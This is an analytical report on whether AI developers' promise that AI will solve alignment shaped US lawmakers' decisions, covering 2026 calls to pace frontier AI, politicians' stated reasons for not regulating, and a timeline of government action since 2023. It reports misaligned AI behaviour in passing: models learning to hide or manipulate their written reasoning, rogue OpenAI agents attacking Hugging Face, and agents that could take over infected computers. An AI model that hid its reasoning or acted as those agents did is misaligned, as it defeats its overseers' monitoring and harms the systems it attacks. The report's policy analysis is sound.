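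News coverage simplified Anthropic's position. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was "urging an industrywide pause", when it had asked for the option of one. This made Anthropic sound more worried than it was. When journalists and aides drop qualifications, they may overstate developers' concern as well as understate it, so lawmakers won't necessarily end up too optimistic about AI risk.

Anthropic also planned to talk to lawmakers about recursive self-improvement over the following months, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). Those conversations would have been an obvious time to mention automated alignment, but what Anthropic said in them isn't public.

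The staff letter "Pacing the Frontier" followed on July 28. According to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), 1,134 people signed it on the first day, and both OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed it. A copy of the list that akrolsmir saved that day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) shows 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. About a quarter of the signatories were anonymous.

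The letter's signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this is a request to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one. A late pause would depend on such preparation. The letter mentions three uses for the extra time, none of which requires AI to do alignment research: addressing emerging risks, developing security measures and strengthening oversight.

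At least one signatory did have that in mind. In comments reprinted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Drake Thomas of Anthropic calls the letter's list a little vague and adds his own. With slower AI development, he would like to "put tons of effort into the automation of alignment research", along with better tools for seeing inside models and outside auditors with enough money and practice to oversee the companies. Thomas puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction, or worse, at something like 40%. He wants more time partly because he believes AI could help solve alignment.

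Dean Ball, who also signed, wrote that most of the signatories he knew wanted only a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress "still much faster than even today's rate". Lawmakers who read only the letter could not have known how much the signatories wanted to slow down or what they would do with the extra time.

Pachocki's September essay connects automated alignment with slowing down more fully than any of these. He wants developers to steer automated research so that alignment and monitoring improve along with AI's abilities, and to slow down together where they lack confidence in their safety measures. One of OpenAI's three priorities is to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on the alignment problem. He says this is so urgent that OpenAI has chosen not to put extra effort into improving its models at mathematics.

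Pachocki also gives a reason why people might need AI's help. Researchers lack a satisfactory theory of how models generalize, and he doubts they can develop one soon, "at least without the help of more powerful AI". On its own, that would be an argument for hurrying. But he also reports that OpenAI is gradually losing its main way of checking models, which is to read their written reasoning:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those messages in training, which can teach a model to hide things.
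- Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.
- They are also getting smarter at tasks they do without writing any reasoning down.

He thinks these problems may be solvable, but for now they mean the AI systems best able to do alignment research are also becoming harder to check. He therefore wants developers to scale up only as fast as confidence in safety allows. In the example of the six-month pause, people would be able to check less and less of AI's growing output as a share of the total.

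About a week later, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he gives two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since around the summer of 2026, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. The second is the attack on Hugging Face. He worries that in 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly aligned as the ones in that attack, but more capable, could take over the internet using a huge number of infected computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

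Amodei proposes three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic committed to immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law would otherwise get in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

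He adds that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He would like agreements with authoritarian governments, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he considers the speed limit harder to achieve than a ban on uses such as making biological weapons, but argues that a country would lose little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast".

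In explaining how the time would help, Amodei gives AI a more passive role than Pachocki does. His "gold mine" is a collection of models for researchers to examine. He lists automated research and development among his reasons for worry, as he did in the policy proposals he published in June.

In November he suggested a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Such a law could easily delay the automated researchers that the promise depends on. It could avoid that delay by restricting AI research on capabilities and leaving alignment research alone, but somebody would then have to tell the two apart. Pachocki's observation that they are "very intertwined" suggests that this would be difficult. Training models on human feedback, for instance, advanced alignment and also helped turn them into popular products.

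### What lawmakers took from the calls to slow down

Altman told reporters on Capitol Hill that he had talked with White House officials about the need to slow AI development, and that OpenAI had helped shape the wording of the staff letter (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that some policymakers, including Senator Bernie Sanders, echoed the signatories' concerns.

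In August, Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and told them to pause AI development. In the text that Mowshowitz reprints, Sanders cites the staff letter as support and says its signatories wanted "a pause button". He goes further than the signatories, who had asked the government to create a way to pause development. He also quotes each company's earlier commitment to stop if its AI became too dangerous, and warns that he and his Senate colleagues will act if the companies don't. He doesn't discuss whether AI might solve alignment.

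In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September, the lawmakers who led the writing of three state laws on advanced AI also called on the leading developers to work together, and said that coordinated efforts to pace AI are probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. They objected to companies' "rush to build highly capable AI systems before solving problems of alignment and safety". The plan for automated alignment follows the order they objected to, since it involves building capable AI first and then using it to work on alignment. But the lawmakers may have been reacting to the Hugging Face attack without having the plan in mind.

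Sanders and the state lawmakers were already among the politicians most inclined to regulate AI, and they may have quoted the developers because it helped their case. Still, their letters show that when developers talked about slowing down in 2026, some lawmakers listened and became more insistent.

### Calling for a slowdown while continuing to build

Many critics doubt that the companies mean it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race he wanted to slow. It was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. In a shorter post about the same essay, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) adds that Amodei was very concerned about AI but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". He argues that the bank supervisors Amodei cites as a precedent for the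 proposed evaluators have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. He concludes that the industry can't be trusted to restrain itself.

The timing of several announcements has encouraged this suspicion. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* days after filing confidentially to go public. It adds that critics have long accused the company of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by calling them dangerous. Axios reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which the company called a generational leap, within days of Pachocki's warning that no lab could responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

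Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause some training while they investigated their models' behavior. OpenAI also put off going public that year while it continued its safety work, according to ABC News. These decisions probably cost the companies more than a marketing campaign would have, which suggests that their concern for safety was not purely marketing.

Anthropic says it hasn't stopped alone because a pause by one company would do little except change who is in front. Geoffrey Irving, who had recently left the UK's AI Security Institute, disagrees in remarks that Mowshowitz reprints. Irving argues that developers are not in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by continuing no matter what the others do. He thinks the danger has become so great that it isn't rational for anyone at a leading developer to work on capabilities, and that each person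 or company that stops makes it easier for others to follow. But he accepts that this depends on how dangerous the situation is, which is much of what the two sides dispute.

In public, the companies mostly cite competition and defense as their reasons to keep building. Pachocki writes that OpenAI focuses on recursive self-improvement because it is "the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research". CA23 suspects from Anthropic's actions that its real strategy is to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use its lead for alignment research. If so, the promise may influence Anthropic's decisions more than it features in what the company tells lawmakers. But this is one outsider's interpretation, and Amodei denies that Anthropic's approach means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

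Anthropic said in November that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this offer so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 50, when the driver ought to stop. He now thinks 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50. Even if dangerous abilities were six generations of Claude away, as he supposes for the sake of argument, the 14-day waits would add up to only 84 days.

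As worded, the commitment leaves Anthropic free to use each new model for alignment research during those two weeks. If AI multiplied that research by ten and people could check all of it, each wait would yield about four and a half months' worth of research at today's pace. If people could check only twice today's output, each wait would yield four weeks' worth.

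## What reasons do lawmakers and officials give for not acting?

US politicians who oppose or want to delay AI rules usually say that China would pull ahead, that regulation would hold back American companies, or that the danger is exaggerated. Others distrust the companies asking for rules, or think Congress doesn't understand AI well enough to write them. None of the politicians quoted below argues that rules are unnecessary because AI will solve alignment. Vice President JD Vance came closest in September 2026, when he recommended "good cyber defense", but he was talking about hackers.

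Most of the remarks date from September. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit Anthropic after four months and given up his shares, posted that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, then called for urgent action. Reporters also asked more reluctant members to explain their position, so an unusual number of reasons are on the record.

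These quotes show that politicians give a reason, but not how many of them hold it, because reporters chose whom to ask and what to print. Only a survey of a representative sample of legislators could show how many do. The quotes are also all from the United States, so they aren't evidence of how UK ministers or EU officials explain their decisions.

| Reason | Example | What the speaker opposed or doubted |
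|---|---|---|
| Competition with China | House Speaker Mike Johnson, September 13, 2026 | An emergency moratorium on AI development |
| Harm to innovation | Senator Ted Cruz, May 2025 | Rules like Europe's |
| Disbelief in extreme risk | President Donald Trump, September 14, 2026 | Guardrails in general |
| Suspicion of companies' motives | Representative Brad Knott, September 2026 | Rules that large companies ask for |
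| Lack of time or expertise | Representative Ralph Norman, September 2026 | Acting before the end of the year |
| Committee powers | Unnamed House members, September 2026 | A new committee on AI |
| Trust in the companies | Johnson, September 29, 2026 | Mandatory guardrails |
| Trust that AI will solve alignment | None among these remarks | |

### China as a reason to keep going

Johnson told CNN on September 13 that Congress had to resist "imposing some sort of emergency moratorium", as Phifer reported in *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (2026). He wanted the companies' leaders to meet with members of Congress and work out the right balance.

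Murphy (2026), in *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, summarized Mike Johnson as saying that China would overtake the United States if the government began to regulate AI. The fuller quotation in *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026) is narrower: "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us." Johnson's argument is much stronger against a moratorium, which would stop American developers, than against a duty to report accidents, which would hardly slow them down.

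Lawmakers were citing competition from other countries as a reason to hesitate over regulating AI before OpenAI announced its plan for automated alignment in July 2023. That May, after Sam Altman first testified to the Senate, reporters asked members of the House what worried them about AI. Fox News' *Lawmakers reveal AI concerns over 'future of humanity'* quotes Representative Mike Gallagher as saying that "the overall risk is allowing China to win the AI race". Representative Anna Paulina Luna pointed out that other countries would continue even if the United States regulated. At least this reason for hesitating, then, did not start with OpenAI's Superalignment team, although the team's promise could have reinforced it later.

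Gallagher named a second risk, that AI "escapes our control", and Luna thought people needed to step back and consider what they were doing. By September 2026, Luna wanted Congress to hold a special session on AI, so a lawmaker's long-standing concern about China does not rule out support for government action.

The worry about China also divided senators at the September 30 hearing on rogue AI. Senator Gary Peters, a Democrat, said policymakers were caught "between a rock and a hard place", because slowing down could put the country at a disadvantage if China didn't slow down too. Senator Joni Ernst, a Republican, said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." She wanted developers to keep improving AI while strengthening safeguards.

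Senator Ruben Gallego doubted what he called "this whole China hypothesis". As Liu reports, he asked why a country that severely restricts the internet and social media would let rogue AI agents loose in its economy. Those restrictions are a good reason to think that China will control how people use AI. But Chinese companies could obey strict rules at home and still build more capable models, so he only partly answers Peters and Ernst. In PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026), Senator Mark Warner said the country could make AI safer without losing the race.

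In Liu's report, neither Peters nor Ernst uses the promise that AI will solve alignment. Peters left the dilemma between losing to China and losing control of AI unresolved, and Ernst called for safeguards. If Peters feared both outcomes, he could have argued that the country should race now and let more capable systems work out how to control their successors. That argument was readily available, since witnesses had just described companies' plans to automate AI research.

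### Harm to innovation

At a Senate hearing on AI competitiveness in May 2025, Cruz asked whether the country should embrace its history of entrepreneurial freedom or adopt "the command and control policies of Europe". *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, by thezvi, paraphrases much of the hearing as satire but puts speakers' exact words in quotation marks. It records almost no mention of catastrophic risks and none of human extinction, apart from one senator's remark about the Terminator films. Because hardly anyone had raised the problem of alignment, the senators had little need of a promise to solve it.

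Altman, a witness, supported Cruz's general view. He said it would be "disastrous" to require developers to have their systems vetted before release, and wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". In 2023 he had proposed a licensing agency for powerful AI. When Senator Brian Schatz asked in 2025 whether having no rules at all would work, Altman said it would not, but added that he had become more afraid of policy going too far. He did not suggest that AI would make regulation unnecessary.

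Politicians who want rules also feel they have to answer this objection. In September 2026 Representative Mike Lawler, a Republican, and Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, promoted a bill to help organizations identify and cut off rogue AI agents on their networks. Lawler told reporters that the bill "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation". Representative Nathaniel Moran, who had asked about AI doing its own research at a hearing the year before, wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and called for careful policymaking to reduce the risks.

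The innovation argument gives lawmakers a reason to prefer less burdensome rules. It justifies having no rules only if even the lightest ones are too burdensome or do no good. Cruz avoided the question of whether light rules would be worthwhile by presenting the choice as one between freedom and European-style regulation.

### Doubts about the danger

Trump denied that there was a serious problem to solve. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) quotes a September 14 post in which he called himself "the Hoax Buster" and dismissed as a hoax the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world. The same day, he told a technology conference by speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over". *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that he also wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

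Vance was milder but agreed about the most extreme scenarios. After a White House meeting with technology executives on September 29, he said many Americans imagine that AI will become Skynet, the computer system that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. "That's just not gonna happen," he said, according to IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026). He thought the real danger was careless people building products that hurt someone.

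Other skeptics objected to the tone of the warnings. David Sacks, an investor who was Trump's AI czar for a year and still advises him, told CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Representative Troy Downing, a Republican who founded a software company and once worked as a research scientist, saw "a false sense of urgency".

Some Democrats had doubts too. One ranking member, the most senior member of the minority party on a committee, told Solender, "I think he's wrong," referring to Coxon. The lawmaker, who asked not to be named, said people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility, but also thought Congress needed "a better handle" on AI.

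Disbelief in the danger leads to the same inaction as the promise that AI will solve alignment, but for a different reason. OpenAI, in making that promise, admits that today's methods won't control superintelligence, while someone who thinks a robot takeover is a hoax sees no problem for automated alignment to solve. In 2026, a lawmaker looking for a reason not to worry could get one from the president without hearing anything about alignment research.

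Some of these skeptics may still have absorbed the technical optimism that surrounds the promise that AI will solve alignment. In the remarks IANS quotes, Vance doesn't explain why AI won't become Skynet. He might think that it's impossible, or that engineers will find a way to prevent it. Only the second view involves solving alignment, and even then he might expect people to solve it rather than AI.

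### Doubts about the people giving the warnings

Several politicians became more suspicious when AI companies themselves asked for regulation. According to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* (2026), Vance said on September 14 that it felt "a little bit weird" to have so many of them begging the government to regulate them, and compared it to a Trojan horse. He did not say what he thought the requests concealed. In the same conversation, he said the administration was concerned about AI and wanted to "regulate smartly".

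Prior (2026) reports in *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings* that Knott, a Republican from North Carolina, explained that he distrusts large companies that want to use "big government to suppress competition". This is a reasonable concern about any rule large companies propose, because they can afford lawyers and safety tests that would ruin a small company. But it is also a reason to limit rules to the largest developers, as OpenAI had suggested that month, and not necessarily to have no rules.

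Trump gave almost the opposite explanation. He asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy", as Stan reported in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (2026). If he was right that the rules would bankrupt the companies, they could hardly be a scheme to protect the companies from competition. Both men still concluded that the request for regulation was suspicious.

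Downing thought that executives who feared their own technology should stop building it, and said "there's something else going on there". OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause some training in 2026, though Anthropic argues that stopping alone would mainly change which company leads.

Sacks went further and suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Basu reports that Sacks and the other hosts of the podcast *All-In* speculated about a coordinated "psyop" connected with the election and competition from AI models that anyone can download. Coxon had given up shares in a company that was about to go public, which is some evidence that he meant what he said but doesn't show that he was right.

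This suspicion should also make lawmakers less receptive to the promise that AI will solve alignment. If Knott believes AI companies exaggerate the danger to serve their own interests, he has just as much reason to think they would exaggerate how easily AI can remove it. People aren't always this consistent, and a company is easier to believe when it says you don't have to do anything. But no politician discussed here distrusts the companies' warnings while trusting their plan for alignment.

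### Too little time and knowledge

On September 16, Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana tried to pass a bill on the Senate floor that would have required AI companies to have a kill switch for rogue AI. His fellow Republican Rand Paul blocked it. Paul said the next day that regulating a whole industry after one day on the floor would be "crazy", and that senators should first debate the rules and hear from people who work in AI. Paul was objecting to Kennedy's method, and a senator who strongly favored regulation could make the same objection.

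However, Congress had had several years to hold that debate. Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) reports that Chuck Schumer met with lawmakers and technology executives in 2023 to sketch out a plan, and that Congress had passed no guardrails on AI development since. When Solender wrote in September 2026, the House had four working days left before the election, and many Democrats were already talking about taking up AI in 2027 if they won a majority.

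Other members said the subject was too hard. Asked whether Congress should act before the end of the year, Norman, a South Carolina Republican, told Fox News Digital, "It's too complex a subject. You've got to understand it." Representative Jimmy Patronis of Florida doubted that Congress had the expertise to tell a new industry what to do. He did want AI to have a kill switch and suggested repealing Section 230, which protects technology companies from liability for what other people post.

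The anonymous ranking member wanted to leave the expertise to a select committee on AI. Gallego had proposed a bipartisan one, and Representative Ted Lieu had privately suggested one to House Democratic leaders. The ranking member said it would be "a waste" for staff to spend their time learning extensively about AI when the new committee could do it for them.

Some members privately objected that a select committee might interfere with existing committees' powers. Most of Solender's sources still thought the proposal had wide support and a decent chance of success. The dispute over powers was an obstacle to organizing the work, and these members were not arguing that AI needed no rules.

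A lawmaker whose office knows little about AI has probably not thought much about the promise that AI will solve alignment. That promise is reassuring only to someone who knows that developers can't reliably control systems more capable than people. A lawmaker who learns about the problem and the proposed solution in the same briefing may be more struck by the problem.

But ignorance could also make the promise more persuasive. An aide who hasn't studied alignment may take an executive's word for it without asking who checks the AI's research. An office with no time for AI would also struggle to tell the strong form of the promise from the conditional form. So lawmakers who know little about AI are less likely to have heard the promise, but also less likely to challenge it if they do.

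### Trust in a technical fix

Vance expressed faith in technology most clearly among these politicians, in a remark about cyber defense. He said that the most obvious danger of advanced models so far was their "remarkable ability to enable hackers to hack into systems". He answered that "the best weapon against cyber offense is good cyber defense", and argued that the companies exposed to such attacks were well placed to build technology to patch software and protect computer systems.

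This argument is about cybersecurity, not alignment. Vance was describing people who use AI to break into computers, and a model that helps a hacker may be doing what its user intends. Stronger defenses at Hugging Face might have kept OpenAI's agents out in July, but the agents would still have tried to get in.

Besides cyber defense, he relied on competition and existing product liability law, which he expected to make companies careful. "Let's actually try what has worked in the past," he said, and he was willing to build on that if it failed. He did say that carefully written government regulations could make people safer.

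Senator Josh Hawley also favored liability, but he wanted a new law to make companies pay for attacks by their AI agents. His call for new regulation put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told Liu that existing laws might already apply to the attack on Hugging Face, but that without a clearer law there would be "a lot of confusing case law". Vance's plan to try the old rules first could therefore leave companies unsure for years about what they owe. It also works badly for the worst outcomes, because no company could pay for a catastrophe large enough to threaten a country.

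Other politicians trust the companies. On the morning of the White House meeting, Johnson said of AI guardrails, "I hope it's voluntary." He thought the companies could see "the handwriting on the wall" and would want to show the public they would act "in a very safe way", according to Political Wire's *Mike Johnson Hopes AI Guardrails Are ‘Voluntary’* (2026). Sacks likewise told CBS News that developers were responsible for making their technology safe.

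Senator Tim Sheehy of Montana came closest to saying that AI's makers had the risk of AI turning on humans under control. At the May 2025 hearing, he told Altman and three other executives that he worried about "Terminator and Skynet coming after us", and that knowing "you guys are behind the wheel" made him sleep better at night. He may well have been joking, since he immediately asked each of them to say in five words or less what they needed from the government to win the AI race. Even if he meant it, he was trusting the four executives, not a future AI system.

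A politician can be very optimistic about AI without drawing this conclusion. Patronis said AI was "going to cure cancer" and find ways to get rid of other diseases, and someone with that view could easily believe that AI will also solve alignment. But in the same answer he said that AI needed oversight and a kill switch.

The companies' plans can still matter when a politician has never heard of them. In September 2026, OpenAI told policymakers that it was building automated researchers to work on alignment. If Johnson leaves safety to OpenAI, he is leaving part of it to that plan, even if nobody has told him about it. This wouldn't count as uptake or reliance, because he wouldn't be repeating the promise or giving it as a reason. But if the plan failed, the public would be no better protected than if he had believed in it.

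### Why the stated reasons may not be the real ones

A stated reason for not acting may be only part of the explanation, as with the White House's plan to review new models. In May 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model worried officials enough that they considered government oversight of the most advanced models before their release. Trump then weakened the plan, which would have allowed 90 days for a review. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) reports that he did this after Sacks and industry leaders warned that three months was an eternity in AI and that American companies could slow down while China raced ahead.

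Worry about China may have persuaded Trump, but Basu describes other reasons for him to like the AI boom. It had brought data centers, power plants and a rising stock market, and technology executives were competing for his attention. Sacks co-chairs the president's science council, where Mark Zuckerberg and the investor Marc Andreessen also sit. A White House spokesman, Kush Desai, said Trump listens to "a variety of opinions" and that his contact with technology leaders has widened America's lead. An official can truthfully say he is worried about China even if he weakened a rule because an important ally asked him to.

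In this case, people from the industry helped change a policy. Basu reports that they said the review would take too long and that China would benefit. They may have made other arguments in private, but none of the known ones is that AI will solve alignment.

Republicans in Congress also had to consider the president. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributed the difficulty of reaching a consensus partly to Trump's opposition to regulation. Kennedy said there was "no appetite in my caucus" to do anything. A member who privately wanted rules but didn't want to contradict the president seven weeks before an election could say that the subject was complex and needed more study, which would be hard to dispute because the subject is in fact complex.

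Representative Jay Obernolte, who leads the House's AI task force, did speak up. He said that "the sooner we can act, the better" and worried about a disaster like Chernobyl. He avoided a conflict with Trump by interpreting the president's posts as a warning about excessive regulation, which Obernolte also opposed. That was a generous reading, because Trump had written that a strong president was the only guardrail AI needed.

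Money may also have had an effect. Basu reports that Sacks had endorsed a midterm campaign operation worth more than $100 million to support Trump's AI agenda and punish candidates who wanted tougher rules. A candidate who changed position to avoid becoming a target would be unlikely to admit it. Democrats also had electoral reasons for what they said. Representative Greg Landsman called regulating AI "so straightforward" and mocked Johnson for not caring, which is easier to do when the other party controls Congress.

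Some of the government's reasons may not be public. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that officials and companies were working together on secret safety measures. Officials who knew about those measures might oppose new rules because they thought the government was already dealing with the danger. Companies could also have explained automated alignment to officials during this work, but no public evidence shows that they did.

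A lawmaker who relied on the promise that AI will solve alignment might prefer to talk about China, because the promise is awkward to explain to voters, just as it is awkward for executives to explain to senators. The anonymous ranking member had less reason to be careful, since Solender had agreed not to print a name. This lawmaker thought the warning was wrong and did not want to spend staff time on the subject. In the comments Solender quotes, the lawmaker never mentions the possibility that AI will solve the problem.

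## Did governments do less when the promise was prominent?

Governments did not consistently do less when the promise that AI will solve alignment was prominent. They were very active in the second half of 2023, just after OpenAI announced its four-year goal, and members of Congress wrote their strictest AI bills in late 2026, when automated research was often in the news. Washington turned away from AI rules most sharply in early 2025, when OpenAI had stopped mentioning automated alignment in what it sent to governments. Elections, competition with China and security incidents explain these changes better than the promise does.

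If the promise reassures officials, they should do less while companies are making it prominently and more once it has lost credibility.

| Period | The promise in public | What the mechanism predicts | What governments did |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2023 | Prominent: OpenAI announces its four-year goal | Less action | Voluntary commitments, a US executive order, the Bletchley summit, a deal on the EU's AI Act |
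| May–September 2024 | Damaged: OpenAI dissolves the team | More action | California's legislature passes SB 1047 and the governor vetoes it |
| January–September 2025 | Quiet: absent from OpenAI's reports and letters to governments | More action | The US drops federal rules; California enacts a narrower law, SB 53 |
| October–December 2025 | Prominent: OpenAI sets dates for automated researchers | Less action | New York enacts a weakened RAISE Act; President Trump moves against state laws |
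| 2026 | Prominent, usually with conditions | Less action | Many bills in Congress, but no federal law on frontier AI |

What companies say in public is only a rough guide to what officials heard, because officials also talk to companies in private.

### 2023: a burst of activity

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on July 5, 2023. Sixteen days later, it joined six other companies in making voluntary safety commitments to the White House. On October 30, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest new models to share safety test results with the government. That week, the EU and 28 countries, including China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park that warned that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. The UK and the US each set up an institute to test AI models. In December, EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act, which puts legal duties on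 developers of general-purpose models.

This is the opposite of what the mechanism predicts. Only the White House commitments fit the prediction reasonably well, because the government accepted pledges from companies when it could have asked Congress for a law. But the White House had called in the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft in May, two months before OpenAI announced the team, so it may well have already chosen this approach.

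The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 explains the timing better. By the following spring, leading scientists and executives were comparing the danger from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. OpenAI's July announcement may have added to the alarm, since it included a warning about human extinction along with the four-year goal.

### 2024: the pledge collapses

OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024. At the Seoul summit that month, governments again settled for voluntary commitments, this time from 16 companies. If the promise had been holding regulation back, governments should have become stricter after the team was dissolved. Some senators did use the pledge to question whether OpenAI kept its word.

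California came closest to a binding rule. In August its legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan and to be able to shut their models down, and it would have let the state sue them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

Newsom did not mention AI doing alignment research in his veto message. He worried that a law covering only the largest models would give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He agreed with the bill's supporters that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed the bill, as had several Democratic members of Congress from California, including Nancy Pelosi. OpenAI argued that the bill would slow innovation and that the federal government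 should deal with such risks. With so much of the AI industry in his state, Newsom had reasons to veto the bill whether or not he had heard of automated alignment.

The year is a weak test anyway, because people kept making the promise after the team ended. Leopold Aschenbrenner made his case for it in *Situational Awareness* in June 2024.

### 2025: Washington changes direction

In early 2025, OpenAI sent governments a progress report and a letter asking for lighter rules, and neither mentioned automated alignment. Officials did not then appear to become more worried, although the mechanism implies that they should have. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office. At the Paris summit in February, Vice President JD Vance said that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The US and the UK declined to sign the summit's statement, and days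 later the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In May, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years.

The change of president explains most of this. The Republican Party had promised to repeal Biden's order in its platform of July 2024, six months before Trump took office. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek also released a model that rivaled the best American ones, which made competition with China more urgent. Someone may have told the new officials in private that AI would solve alignment, but they didn't need that reason to repeal an order their party had already promised to repeal.

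The Senate and California did not follow the White House. In July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on state AI laws from the budget bill. On September 29, exactly a year after his veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise concerns.

SB 53 also covers automated research, at least indirectly. It requires developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from models they use internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Those models would include any that do the company's research. California therefore had a rule covering automated research a month before OpenAI announced when it expected to have automated researchers.

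### OpenAI's target dates

On October 28, 2025, OpenAI said it was aiming for an automated research intern by September 2026 and a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. Over the next two months, governments became more lenient. On December 11, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Later that month, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act, but only after lawmakers agreed to weaken it. The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million, and New York dropped a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

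These two months fit the mechanism better than any other part of the sequence, but probably by coincidence. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act in June, and companies had spent months lobbying Hochul to change it. Her changes brought it close to SB 53, which Newsom had signed before OpenAI set its dates. Republicans in Congress had been trying to block state AI laws since May.

### 2026: dangerous models and rogue agents

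In June 2026, before the public knew about the attack on Hugging Face, two members of Congress released a draft AI bill. Trump had just signed an order setting up voluntary government reviews of new frontier models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the 269-page draft, called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The draft included rules for developers and a three-year block on state laws about AI development.

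Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill that overrode state laws, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. Trahan wrote that the announcement of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model moved her to act. The model already had these abilities, and learning of them made her more willing to legislate. At the state level, Illinois had passed its own frontier safety bill a few weeks earlier, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

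On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part of their draft about overseeing frontier AI as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls seven weeks from draft to bill fast for Congress on any subject. News of the Hugging Face attack was breaking that week and may have hurried the sponsors, but they had already written most of the bill.

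The attack had a clearer effect on the proposals that followed. Senator Bernie Sanders referred to it on September 3 when he announced a bill to ban superintelligence, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports. The same day, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced their Stop Rogue AI Act. It would have the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write guidelines for using AI agents safely, though Common Dreams points out that companies could ignore them. On September 16, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), joined Consumer Reports, Common Cause and others in a letter to Senate leaders. They cited the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts as reasons for binding standards set by the government rather than the companies.

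Brad Carson, ARI's president, also connected the attack to automated research. In *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow* (2026), he suggests that OpenAI's use of AI in its own research and development may have made it lax about overseeing the environment where it trained the agents. He gives no direct evidence for this, and he leads a group that campaigns for regulation. But if he's right, automating research helped cause the incident that alarmed Congress, even though OpenAI was counting on such automation to make AI safer.

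### Alarm about automated research

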